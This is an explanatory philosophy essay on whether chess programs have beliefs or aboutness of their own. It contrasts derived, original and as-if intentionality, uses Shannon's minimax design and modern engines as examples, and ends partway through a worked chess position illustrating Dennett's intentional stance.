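# Derived and Original Intentionality, and the Intentional Stance toward Chess Computers

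## Aboutness, and what a chess program does

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not themselves about anything (Dennett and Haugeland 1987, *Intentionality*). People have this property if anything does, but philosophers disagree about whether a chess computer has it. Something in the computer's memory stands for the position on the board, and people who play against it naturally say that it wants to win a pawn or thinks its king is safe. Many philosophers reply that the machine's states are about chess only because people build, use or interpret it (derived intentionality), while human thoughts are about things in their own right (original intentionality).

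The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the chess computer to argue against that view. He gave the name "intentional stance" to the method of predicting what a thing will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he held that anything we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires. He later argued that human intentionality is as derived as the machine's. Judging these claims requires a clearer understanding of aboutness and a fairly exact idea of what happens inside a chess program.

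### What it is to be about something

Medieval philosophers coined the word "intentionality" from a Latin verb meaning to point or aim at, and it has little to do with doing things on purpose. An intention to castle next move has intentionality, but so does a fear of losing or a memory of yesterday's game. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats the resemblance between "intention" and "intentionality" as a source of confusion, because intentions are one example of intentionality among many, no more central than beliefs.

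The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived the term "intentionality" in 1874. He held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that no merely physical phenomenon has anything like it, a claim philosophers now call Brentano's thesis. Someone who loves must love something, for example, and someone who judges must affirm or deny something.

Both halves of the thesis face apparent counterexamples. Pains and itches seem to be mental without being about anything, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* adds undirected anxiety and depression. Speaks thinks the case of pain is weaker than it looks, because people feel a pain in some part of the body, and perhaps the pain is about that part. The claim that only mental things have intentionality, which is the half that matters for machines, appears false because words, maps and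 fuel gauges are all about something and none of them is a state of mind. The best defence, according to Speaks, is to restrict the claim to original intentionality. On this view, words and gauges derive their aboutness from minds, and only minds have aboutness that is not derived. If that is right, a chess computer either has a mind or has no aboutness of its own.

Brentano also concluded that mental phenomena could not be physical. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but they must then explain how a physical thing, such as a brain, can be about anything. This is hard partly because aboutness is so unlike ordinary relations, such as sitting on a chair or working for a company. Dennett and Haugeland identify three peculiarities of aboutness.

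First, the object need not exist. Nobody can sit on a chair that isn't there, but a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one, and a chess player can spend ten minutes defending against a threat that is nowhere on the board. We can't explain this by saying that the person wants an idea, which does exist, because anyone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one and still wants the diamond. When the object does exist, the thought is also about the object and not an idea of it. Someone who believes that London is crowded has a belief about the city itself.

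Whether it is true that someone hopes or believes something can also depend on how we describe the object. If I am sitting next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then I am sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anybody thinks. But if I hope that Jones will marry my sister, it does not follow that I hope the Mad Strangler will.

The remaining peculiarity is that a belief's identity depends on what it is about. A chair stays the same chair whoever sits on it, but a belief that a certain frog is green cannot become a belief about a house and still be the same belief.

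In 1911 Brentano wrote that a person who thinks of something must exist but the thing need not, so it might be better to call the connection between them "quasi-relational".

### The substitution test, and what it misses

Twentieth-century philosophers in the English-speaking world mostly approached the problem indirectly, by studying the sentences people use to report beliefs. In *Notes on Existence and Necessity*, the logician Quine tested whether a true sentence stays true when one name is replaced with another name for the same thing. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman, so if Cicero was an orator, Tully was an orator. But suppose the sentence "Philip is unaware that Tully denounced Catiline" is true. Replacing "Tully" with "Cicero" very likely makes it false, because Philip knows all about Cicero but has never heard the name "Tully". Similarly, Philip can believe that Tegucigalpa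 is in Nicaragua without believing that the capital of Honduras is in Nicaragua, even though Tegucigalpa is the capital of Honduras.

Quine called constructions that block the swap referentially opaque. "Believes that", "hopes that" and "fears that" are all opaque. The Mad Strangler case is a looser example of the same phenomenon. Dennett and Haugeland argue that opacity also covers the other two oddities. For example, "Santa Claus" and "Poseidon" both refer to nothing, yet believing that Santa Claus is generous is different from believing that Poseidon is generous.

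The test is a poor way to detect minds, though in 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed a criterion of the mental along these lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives counterexamples in both directions. Anyone who saw the French writer Romain Gary also saw Ajar, because "Ajar" was another name for Gary. Swapping the names keeps the report true, even though seeing someone looks like a good case of a mind directed at an object. Conversely, a compass indicates where the North Pole is, but it would not indicate where polar bears live even if they lived exactly there. Swapping descriptions can therefore make a report about a compass false, yet hardly anyone thinks compasses have beliefs. The sentence "the program believes that its queen is in danger" may well be opaque, but that is a fact about the sentence and does not settle whether the program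 has a mind.

The content of a state or symbol is what it represents. Content is distinct from the thing referred to, which is why, as Speaks explains, the name "Zeus" can have a content even though Zeus doesn't exist. A belief and a desire can have the same content but fail in different ways. For example, if Black's queen is still on the board, a belief with the content "Black's queen is off the board" is false, while a desire with that content is unsatisfied rather than false.

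Philosophers say that a state misrepresents when its content is false of the situation that produced it. Many of them regard the capacity to misrepresent as a requirement for aboutness. Smoke is a sign of fire because fire produces it, and nothing counts as the smoke being wrong, but someone can shout the word "fire" in a building that is not burning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a device arguably cannot be about anything unless it can misrepresent that thing. For the chess computer, it is therefore more useful to ask whether anything in the machine could be false, as opposed to broken or inconvenient, than to ask about opacity.

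### How a program picks a move

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the basic design of a chess program when there were few computers to run it on. He chose chess partly because people generally agreed that playing it well takes thought. Shannon (1950) wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that if a machine played well, we would have to either admit that mechanized thinking is possible or narrow what we mean by thinking. His design has four parts and is simple enough to understand in full.

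Shannon coded the board for the program by giving each of the 64 squares a number from −6 to +6. An empty square is 0, a white pawn is 1, a knight 2, a bishop 3, a rook 4, a queen 5 and a king 6, and the black pieces have the same numbers with a minus sign. White's back rank at the start of the game is therefore 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, 3, 2, 4. Another number, +1 or −1, records whose turn it is, and a complete program would also keep track of things such as castling rights.

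A move generator then lists the legal moves. For a bishop, it goes to the next square along a diagonal and reads the number there. If the number is zero, it adds that move to the list and goes on to the next square. If it finds an enemy piece, it adds the capture and stops. It also stops if it reaches a piece of its own side or the edge of the board. It repeats this for the other three diagonals. After handling every other piece in a similar way, it throws out any move that would leave its own king in check. With only these two parts, a machine could play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against that strategy and generally checkmated it in four or five moves.

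What the random player lacks is any way to tell good positions from bad ones, and that is the job of the evaluation function. It takes a position and returns a single number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. Shannon's illustrative version, in a more compact notation than his, comes to:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's count of something minus Black's: in order, kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, then doubled, backward and isolated pawns (all weaknesses), and finally legal moves. If White has an extra knight, is two pawns down, has five more legal moves than Black and is otherwise level, the score is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. The king's weight is 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else put together. The weights for the major pieces come from chess lore, and Shannon described the 0.5 and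 the 0.1 as his own rough estimates.

The last part is a search through the replies. Suppose the program has White and only two moves to consider, A and B. After A, Black has two replies, and the evaluation function scores the positions they lead to at +3 and −5. After B, Black's two replies lead to 0 and +1. Move A offers the bigger prize, about a bishop's worth. But Black chooses the reply, and a low number is good for Black, so the program scores A at −5, which is roughly a lost rook. It scores B at 0 by the same rule. Then it takes the larger of the two:

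max( min(+3, −5), min(0, +1) ) = max(−5, 0) = 0

So the program plays B. It takes the smallest number at one level and the largest at the level above, a procedure programmers call minimax. An onlooker would say that the program saw through the temptation of A, or expected Black to find the best answer. Philosophers disagree about whether carrying out this procedure is a kind of expecting.

To look further ahead, the program alternates the two operations for as many levels as time allows. It can't reach the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and use its evaluation function on the positions it has reached. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives around a thousand possibilities, and Shannon put the number of variations in a 40-move game at 10^120. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.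 Shannon saw that evaluations would be unreliable if the program stopped at a fixed depth in the middle of an exchange. He proposed following captures and checks until the position settles, and dropping most of the unpromising moves.

### What has changed in current engines

Chess engines still search and evaluate, but people no longer write the evaluation by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, an August 2020 notice from the developers of a free and very strong engine, describes both methods. The older one computed a score from chess concepts that experts had put in, much as Shannon's formula does. The newer one gets the score from a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers that the developers tuned on the evaluations of millions of positions. The engine uses either score in the same kind of search, alpha-beta, which is minimax with a shortcut. In the small tree above,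 a program that has already scored B at 0 can stop examining A as soon as it finds the reply worth −5.

The developers removed the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 16.1. For Stockfish 19, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had scored with a network from Leela, a rival engine. Leela and DeepMind's AlphaZero use a different search method, as *Evolution of a Chess Fish* explains, but they combine a network that scores positions with a search that explores moves in much the same way.

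Chess programs have also become much faster. Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second, so a billion takes it about two seconds. Its developers describe it as stronger than any human even on old machines. They also write that a new feature of the network lets the engine "see" (their quotation marks) which pieces are under threat.

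Shannon used an exchange of queens to show the weakness of his formula for scoring chess positions. After White takes Black's queen, White is nine points ahead until Black takes back. A program that scores the position at that moment stores a number that any chess player would call wrong. Yet the sum is correct, since White does have one more queen than Black. The number is an error only if it is meant to measure who really stands better, and Shannon gave it that purpose. With a trained network, no one wrote the rule that produces the score, though people still chose what to train the network for.

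In Stockfish 15.1, the developers changed the meaning of the +1 score that the engine reports to users. It had been based on the value of one pawn, and they based it instead on the likelihood of winning. A change of scale need not alter the play. If every number in the small tree were doubled, the program would still pick B. People can evidently settle what a reported score means by announcing a convention, but it is much less clear that this could settle what the numbers inside the machine mean, or whether they mean anything when nobody is reading them.

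Does a machine that works this way have beliefs about the game? If its states mean something, where does that meaning come from?

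## Derived, original, intrinsic and as-if intentionality

A shopper writes "milk" on a scrap of paper and takes it to the shop. The note is about milk only because she wrote it with milk in mind and can read it later. If she had always used the word as a private code for candles, the same marks would have been about candles. This is derived intentionality, the aboutness a thing has only because beings with intentionality made it, use it or interpret it that way. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not come from anything else that already has it. The shopper's wish for milk seems to be a good example, since it is about milk whether or not anyone else finds out about it.

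An encyclopedia also has derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland imagine putting one into a computer and turning its index into a system that answers typed questions. Naive users might feel that they were communicating with someone, but the system is still a tool, and people gave it its goal of answering correctly. Their next case is a chess computer, whose goals are a little less slavish because it tries to beat its human opponent and perhaps to trick him. Some of its states represent the current position, and some of its processes investigate what might follow. One still wants to say that it is our tool or toy, and that all of this intentionality is derived too. Dennett and Haugeland call the theme persuasive but remark that it "is not really an argument". They have a point, because each machine in the series is less like a book than the one before, and we need some reason to think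 that the intentionality remains derived however far the series goes.

### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

The American philosopher John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), drew his distinctions with three remarks about thirst. Someone who has drunk nothing all day and says "I am thirsty" reports a real state, which involves a desire to drink. Someone who says "my lawn is thirsty" means only that the lawn lacks water, which would make a person thirsty. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

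In Searle's examples, a person's thirst has intrinsic intentionality, meaning that the state is about something in itself, independently of any observer. A French sentence has derived intentionality. It literally means what French speakers use it to mean, though the same string of letters could have meant something else or nothing. A lawn described as thirsty has only as-if intentionality, which Searle insists is not a kind of intentionality at all but a figure of speech, harmless unless someone takes it literally. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, reads Searle as holding that only intrinsic intentionality belongs to mental states. On this reading, a machine with only derived and as-if intentionality would have no mind.

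"Original" and "intrinsic" are easy to confuse. Aboutness is original if it did not come from something else with aboutness, and intrinsic if it does not depend on observers. "Intrinsic" can also mislead because in ordinary speech it often means "not a matter of relations to other things". The moon has its mass intrinsically in that sense, but it is a satellite only in relation to the earth. If a thought were about frogs because of the thinker's past dealings with frogs, its aboutness would be relational. It could still be original, since frogs have no aboutness themselves. Searle says he is simply stipulating that "intrinsic" means the real thing, as opposed to the as-if and derived cases.

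Searle calls features that aren't intrinsic "observer-relative". Mass and molecules would exist even if there had never been any observers or users, but bathtubs, chairs and nice days for a picnic would not. A thing is a chair only relative to people who use it or regard it as one. Calling something a chair still isn't arbitrary, since some objects are better shaped for sitting on than others.

Searle argues that being a computer, like being a chair, depends on an observer. On the textbook definition of computation, he says, the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He concedes that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal connections between states, would rule out the wall. But he still holds that a physical state is a computational state only relative to someone who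 assigns it that role. If so, a chess computer depends on us both for the meaning of its symbols and for having symbols at all. His concession weakens his case, though, because causal connections exist whether or not anyone observes them, and a defender of computation can say that these connections make a machine a computer. Searle answers that they provide only a pattern, just as a rock in an uninhabited valley can have the shape of a chair without being one.

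A chess program comes under two of these headings. The score on its screen has derived intentionality, because people decided what it means. If an opponent says the program is worried about its king, Searle would treat the remark like the one about the lawn, as attributing only as-if intentionality. He says the same of remarks that a thermostat "perceives" a change of temperature or that a carburettor "knows" when to enrich the mixture.

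Searle thinks that anyone who rejects the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality will end up finding minds everywhere. Everything behaves with some regularity, so everything behaves as if it were following a rule or trying to do something. A falling stone would want to reach the centre of the earth. Searle also quotes a pharmacology article that describes the gut as "a highly intelligent organ" with a highly developed ability to make decisions, and asks whether anyone really sees no difference in principle between the gut and the brain. This is a good argument against people who think that regular behaviour is enough for a mind. It doesn't work against someone who requires more, for instance that talk of beliefs and desires should help us predict things we could not easily predict without it. Stones don't meet that requirement, because attributing desires to them doesn't improve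 our predictions.

### Three sources of borrowed meaning

Philosophers often say that a machine's meanings come from the people who build, use or interpret it, as though it made no difference which. Dennett and Haugeland similarly say that only the shared intention of a soft-drink machine's designers, builders, owners and users makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs. These people usually agree, so it rarely matters which of them we mean, but it does matter with a chess program.

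The designer's purpose sets a standard by which the program can go wrong. Given Shannon's purpose, it is a mistake for the program to score a position as a nine-point lead in the middle of a queen exchange. The standard would still apply if the machine ran all night in an empty room, or if the designer had died.

The same marks can have different meanings under different conventions. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, quotes the philosopher Kenneth Sayre's example that the letters GO mean the opposite of "stop" in English but name a board game in Japanese. *Advertisement for Semantics for Psychology* (1986) suggests that even which letter a mark is may vary, since the ink marks people read as an "A" in Edinburgh might count as an "H" in Chicago. Describing a machine as adding also depends on interpretation. *Interpretational Semantics* says that an adding machine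 physically turns a series of button presses into a display. We describe this as addition by taking the presses to stand for two numbers and the display to stand for their sum.

A convention can also override what the designer had in mind. If two spies agreed to use a chess engine's scores as a code for train times, the scores would be about train times for them, whatever the engine's developers intended.

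A person can also predict the machine's moves by ascribing beliefs to it. Suppose everyone watching a game agrees that the program is worried about its king and will defend it next move. If the program attacks instead, and keeps attacking while its king falls, they were wrong. The spies can't be wrong in this way about what their code means, because their agreement gives it that meaning. Ascribing beliefs to the machine therefore doesn't seem to lend it any meaning. The ascription is either a figure of speech, as Searle believes, or a description of something already true of the machine. "Interpreting" can mean reading a display according to a convention or making sense of what a thing does, and much of the dispute about chess computers depends on distinguishing these two senses.

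### Why a program seems to need an interpreter

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic Engines*, described and then questioned an objection to the idea that computers could think. The objection is that computers have only derived intentionality. They don't mean anything by their tokens, any more than books do, and the tokens "only mean what we say they do". By a token he means any item that a system moves around by rule, such as a chess piece or a numeral. One of his own examples shows that the objection has force.

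Imagine finding a machine that prints strings of digits and arithmetical signs. They look like rubbish. One of them is "=5=1÷". Perhaps, though, the machine uses the familiar signs in an unfamiliar way. On one scheme "=" stands for nine, "5" for "divided by", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for eight, and the string says that 9 ÷ 9 = 8. On another scheme "=" stands for one, "5" for "plus", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for two. Now it says that 1 + 1 = 2. The same two schemes give the following results for three of the machine's outputs:

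| What the machine prints | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |

There are fifteen different tokens (ten digits and five signs), so there are more than a trillion ways to pair them with their fifteen usual meanings. The machine works the same way whichever pairing we choose, because its rules for manipulating tokens don't refer to numbers.

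The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar point in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), where he remarked that the same program might simulate a chess game or the Six-Day War of 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours. According to Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Fodor was criticising artificial intelligence in general and, in particular, procedural semantics, roughly the theory that a word's meaning is a procedure that a machine could carry out. If the same procedure can represent a bishop or a tank, it can't be what makes a word mean "bishop". Someone who had never heard of chess might take the 64 numbers in Shannon's program to represent sectors of desert, their plus and minus signs to represent two armies, and each six to represent a headquarters.

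### How far the outputs narrow the choice

Haugeland's example also contains the reply. Under the first scheme the machine's outputs are wildly false, and under the second they are all true. Nearly all of the trillion schemes yield nonsense, so finding one that makes the outputs true is a real discovery. It also lets us predict what the machine will print. If it has printed "7401", this means "9 − 6 =" under the second scheme, so the next token should be "×", which stands for three. Under the first scheme it means "1 × 4 =", which doesn't help us predict the next token, because that scheme's equations are true only by luck. Haugeland's more basic point is that interpreting something means making sense of it, so a scheme that turns everything the machine prints into random falsehoods has failed as an interpretation.

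McCarthy (1986), a founder of artificial intelligence, compared the problem to codebreaking in a letter to Dennett. A message in cipher hardly ever has two sensible solutions. Shannon, who also designed the chess program, had explained that a second solution becomes extremely improbable once the message carries much more information than the key. McCarthy thought that philosophers' examples of machines with two readings were misleading because they are rare and depend on some symmetry in the problem. He knew of two short cryptograms with two good solutions each, but he expected a reasonably elaborate robot to have only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals.

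This makes the desert war reading harder to defend, because it has to make sense of every move the program makes, not just one position. The two armies would have to take turns, and some units would only travel diagonally. The reading fails as an account of what happened in June 1967. It works better as an account of an imaginary war, but an imaginary war that always follows the rules of chess is very nearly chess with the pieces renamed. Fodor's remark is most convincing for a simpler program than Shannon's.

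Still, some ambiguities remain however long we watch the outputs. Shannon's numbers don't determine whether positive values stand for the light pieces or the dark ones. If we swap the colours throughout, the program plays the same game on a board where the dark side moves first. Haugeland gives a more surprising example using two games. In his version of peg solitaire, a player jumps pegs over one another and removes the jumped pegs until a single peg is left in the centre. In the second game, a player moves certain sets of three dominoes between two baskets, using 33 lettered and numbered dominoes. The games look unrelated but have exactly the same structure. Each domino corresponds to a hole in the board, its basket shows whether the hole contains a peg, and switching three dominoes corresponds to a jump. A program that plays either game also plays the other, and its internal workings don't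 determine which one it is playing.

A connection to the pegs or the dominoes would settle the question. Haugeland uses the word "transducer" for a device that adds tokens when something happens in the surroundings, or that produces movement in response to tokens. Eyes and muscles do similar jobs. If a certain token turns up whenever a rabbit runs by, then "Lo, a flaming giraffe" is a poor reading of it. Likewise, if a chess program has a camera and a mechanical arm, the numbers in its memory will change when somebody moves a wooden bishop. An interpreter who thinks the numbers represent tanks then has to explain why they change with the bishop. The camera rules out tanks and train times, but some doubt remains, since the same number also goes with a pattern of light on the lens and a signal in the cable.

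Even if only one reading of the program's tokens makes sense, the program's intentionality may still be derived. A chronicle in a dead language may also have only one sensible reading, which scholars can discover but not choose, yet it means what it does because of the people who once wrote that language. If a reading is unique, we can't interpret the tokens however we like, but we still don't know where their meaning comes from.

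Haugeland himself doubts the objection because of what a machine can do with its tokens. A book does nothing with the sentences printed in it, which is one reason we take its opinions to be the author's. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them when people attacked them, and change them in the face of contrary evidence. Haugeland says this suggests that the opinions really are the robot's own. If we rule out supernatural explanations, whether something has original intentionality must depend on its structure and on how it would behave in its surroundings, and it is hard to see what such a robot could lack. Searle would say it lacks consciousness, since he holds that only conscious minds have intentionality of their own. Haugeland considered that answer too, but thought that nobody understood consciousness well enough to be sure that genuine understanding requires it or that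 no machine could have it.

A chess program is somewhere between the book and the robot. It revises its scores when a deeper search finds a problem, and acts on the revised scores. But it can't defend a score against a critic, and it never receives evidence about anything except chess.

### The regress argument

One argument for original intentionality doesn't depend on machines at all:

1. Some things are about something only because they borrow their aboutness from something else that has it.
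2. Borrowing cannot go on for ever.
3. So something has aboutness that it did not borrow.

Whether the shopping list establishes the first premise depends on what we mean by borrowing. On Horst's causal definition, a thing has a meaning derivatively if something else has the same meaning and this is at least part of what causes the first thing to have it. The list fits this definition because the shopper's thought about milk caused her to write a word for milk. But a belief I get from a friend fits it too. If he tells me that my king is in danger and I believe him, his belief is part of the reason mine has its content. Hardly anyone in this debate wants to put my belief in the same class as a shopping list.

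The definition confuses what causes a meaning with what the meaning consists in. My friend caused my belief, but the belief's being about my king is now a fact about me. The list is different, because its being about milk is a fact about the people who write and read such lists. The argument is interesting only if "borrowing" means the closer kind of dependence that the list has on those people.

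Borrowing can't go on for ever, if only because there have been a limited number of people and animals in history. A better reason is that interpreting something requires understanding it, and understanding is itself about something. If nothing were about anything until someone interpreted it, each interpreter's understanding would need another interpreter, and no meaning would ever get started. Searle makes a related objection to theories on which the brain is a computer. Someone who buys a computer can interpret what it does, but there is no such person inside the brain. This seems to me a convincing defence of the second premise, at least for meaning that depends on interpretation.

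The conclusion is that the borrowing of meaning stops somewhere, but it leaves open where. Searle and Sayre hold that it stops at mental states such as beliefs. Horst replies that they need to show both that symbols can only have borrowed meaning and that mental states never borrow theirs. In his view, they have established only that familiar symbols, such as those in speech, writing and computers, borrow their meaning, and they have given no argument for the second claim. Fodor agrees that sentences get their meaning from thoughts, but he thinks that thoughts get theirs from symbols in the brain, and that the borrowing ends there. Dennett goes further and argues that human intentionality is derived too. Horst does think that Fodor needs to explain how symbols in the brain get their meaning, because the only way we know of for a symbol to acquire meaning is for someone to interpret it, but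 this doesn't prove that no such explanation is possible.

The argument is compatible with the first unborrowed meaning having developed gradually. Children learn Italian from people who already speak it, but the chain of speakers leads back to people who spoke Latin two thousand years ago, and in no generation did Latin-speaking parents raise Italian-speaking children. Similarly, some simple creature could have had states that varied with the presence of food and steered it towards the food. Its descendants could have had states that did this more flexibly, and much later there could have been animals with beliefs. None of these states would have received its meaning from something that already had fully developed meaning.

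If meaning arose gradually from things that had none, it was not borrowed from anything that already had it, so it counts as original intentionality by our definition. The gradual account therefore doesn't quite refute the argument, but it does undermine the picture of meaning as a special ingredient that minds have always had and that everything else must get from them. Without that picture, the argument gives us no reason to think that meaning could begin only in people and animals, so excluding chess computers requires a separate argument about them.

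### Whether anything is borrowed at all

Horst develops another objection, which threatens the first premise, from hints in Searle and Sayre. He compares words like "meaningful" and "about" with Aristotle's example of the word "healthy". We call both people and food healthy, but in different senses. A healthy person is in good health, while healthy food helps keep people in good health. The second sense depends on the first, since we can't explain what healthy food is without mentioning healthy people. But broccoli doesn't get any health from the people who eat it, and someone who thought that people got their health from a supply of it in the broccoli would have misunderstood the word.

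Perhaps "about" works in the same way. Saying that the shopping list is about milk would then be a claim about people, such as that the shopper wrote it to remind herself to buy milk, or that English speakers use the word "milk" to refer to milk. Her thought is about milk in a different and more basic sense. If so, the list never acquires the property that her thought has, and it is wrong to say that the list borrows it. Horst uses this point against people who hope to explain the meaning of thoughts by positing symbols in the head. If explaining what a symbol means always involves mentioning somebody's thoughts, their explanation is circular.

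I think the comparison with health is imperfect. It sounds slightly comic to say that a boy and his broccoli are both healthy, but not to say that a headline and a belief are both about Paris. A headline can be false in what seems to be the same way as a belief, and we naturally say that someone believed exactly what she read. This suggests that words and thoughts share a property, but it doesn't prove it. A word can be used in two related senses at once without sounding odd, as when we say that a boy and his diet are both healthy. Horst can also accept that a headline and a belief concern the same city while denying that they do so in the same sense.

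If he is right, the meaning of a chess computer's symbols doesn't show that it has a mind, however many symbols it has. The score on the screen can mean that White is winning because people have agreed that it does. But more symbols with that kind of meaning would never amount to a belief, just as filling a warehouse with healthy food doesn't make the warehouse healthy.

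## Predicting a chess computer from the three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three methods, which he called stances, that a player can use to predict a chess computer's next move. He applied all three to the same machine, so only the predictor's method changes.

### One machine, three methods

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. With a chess computer, this would mean tracing the energy of the player's keystrokes through every circuit until the computer printed its reply. Dennett called this a pointless and herculean labour that would nevertheless work in principle. A burnt-out component would not upset the prediction, since it would be among the physical facts included. The predictor can go wrong only by mistaking the facts or the laws, or by miscalculating. In practice, people save the physical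 stance for computers that have obviously broken down. They can predict that an unplugged or flooded machine won't answer without understanding chess.

Taking the design stance means assuming that the machine's parts perform their functions and ignoring what they are made of. A patient person with enough paper could work through Shannon's program by hand, listing the legal moves, scoring the positions and carrying the smallest and largest numbers up the game tree. She would arrive at the computer's move without knowing whether the computer ran on valves or silicon. She could also work in finer detail, treating the multipliers and dividers, or the transistors and switches, as the parts. We take the same stance toward a living tree when we expect heavy pruning to thicken its foliage. These predictions come true only if nothing breaks. If a faulty memory cell turns a 4 into a 5, the computer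 will treat a white rook as a queen, and its move may not match the one on paper.

No one can trace by hand the calculations of a program that examines millions of positions. Dennett claimed that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent can still work out the best move and expect the computer to play it. This is a prediction from the intentional stance, and it assumes that the machine is working as designed and that the design is good enough to find the most rational move. The prediction can therefore fail because the machine breaks down or because the program, though running correctly, is too weak to find that move.

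The predictor looks for the most "rational" move, which here means only the move that best serves certain goals (such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence) under the rules of chess, given the information the computer has. Some of that information may be false, and some may be about the opponent. For example, if the computer has information indicating that its opponent can't see four moves ahead, its most rational move might be a trap that would be foolish against a master.

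Dennett admitted that such predictions are precarious. The predictor may be wrong about the computer's goals or information, or may not play well enough to find the best move, and there may be no single best move. He thought the predictions came true often enough to be useful, and he took this as a measure of the programmers' success.

Which stance to take depends on what the prediction is for. Dennett matched the intentional stance to the opponent, the design stance to the redesigner and the physical stance to the repairman. An opponent has a few minutes to predict the computer's move and doesn't need to know what produces it. Dennett added that anyone is free to refuse the intentional stance toward the computer, but will then lose to it. A redesigner may want to know why the program keeps exposing its king, and saying that it was too eager to win a pawn won't tell her which line of code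 to change. A repairman needs to find the part that failed when the machine no longer follows its program. The same person could take all three stances at different times without contradicting herself.

Dennett also agreed with the redesigner that the opponent's kind of explanation is incomplete. If we say that the computer moved its king because it saw a threat, we take for granted the intelligence that a theory of chess computers should explain. He compared this to taking out a loan, which the theorist must repay by describing a mechanism that does the same job without understanding anything. Minimax is one such mechanism. It replaces the assumption that the computer expects its opponent to find the best reply with an instruction to take the smallest of several numbers.

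Some people accept that a computer has information and goals but not that it has beliefs and desires. Dennett replied that the choice of words doesn't change the prediction. Talking about information and goals also doesn't avoid intentionality, because having information in the relevant sense is more than storing it. His example is a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. In a sense the sheik has all the information in it, but he can't use any of it to decide what to do. In 1971 Dennett stopped short of saying that chess computers really have beliefs, though he later dropped this reservation.

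### Rules for ascribing beliefs and desires

Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the method in more detail:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

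These steps use "ought" in a non-moral sense. As a rule, we should ascribe to the agent belief in all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience so far has made available. Relevance matters because people ignore most of what they could easily learn. Someone in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but she won't have a belief about it unless she has some reason to care.

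The rule leaves out false beliefs, which need a special explanation. Dennett argues that this explanation will consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever, and that Jones wasn't trying to deceive him.

We ascribe desires by starting with the basic ones that people ought to have, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We then add desires for whatever they believe is good for them or is the best means to other things they want. Self-destructive desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. Some desires, such as the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy, are so specific that we could hardly ascribe them to a creature that couldn't talk.

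Finally, we start by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and revise this downward if we have to. A perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, but to predict what it will do, we only need to know whether it will reach the conclusions that matter in its present situation.

One difficulty is that beliefs and desires are evidence for each other. We can infer that a man standing under a tree probably believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and the best evidence that he wants to stay dry may be that he is standing under the tree. Dennett thought we avoid this circularity by assuming that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have. This is easier in chess because the rules define winning, so a predictor rarely has to wonder what goal to attribute to a chess computer. She can also assume it has information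 about where the pieces are and how they move. The remaining question is how much it has worked out from this.

### A knight that the computer should leave alone

Dennett gives the example of a computer that won't take your knight because it knows it would then lose its rook, and it doesn't want to. In the following position, taking the knight would lose the game. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1, a knight on d2 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black, the computer, has a king on g8, a rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is Black's turn.

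Black is a knight behind, and its rook attacks White's knight, which nothing defends. But if the rook takes the knight, White's rook moves to e8 and gives checkmate along the back row. Black's own pawns stop the king from moving forward, White's rook covers the squares on either side of it, and no black piece can take the rook or block the check.

Black has 19 legal moves, and a predictor can sort them by what they would do for a player who wants to win:

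| Black's move | Number of moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rook to d7, d6, d5, d4 or d3, rook takes knight on d2, or rook to e8 | 7 | White can give checkmate on e8 |
| Rook to a8, b8, c8 or f8, or king to h8 | 5 | No immediate checkmate, but Black isn't ready to take the knight safely |
| King to f8, or any of the six pawn moves | 7 | No immediate checkmate, and Black threatens to take the knight safely |

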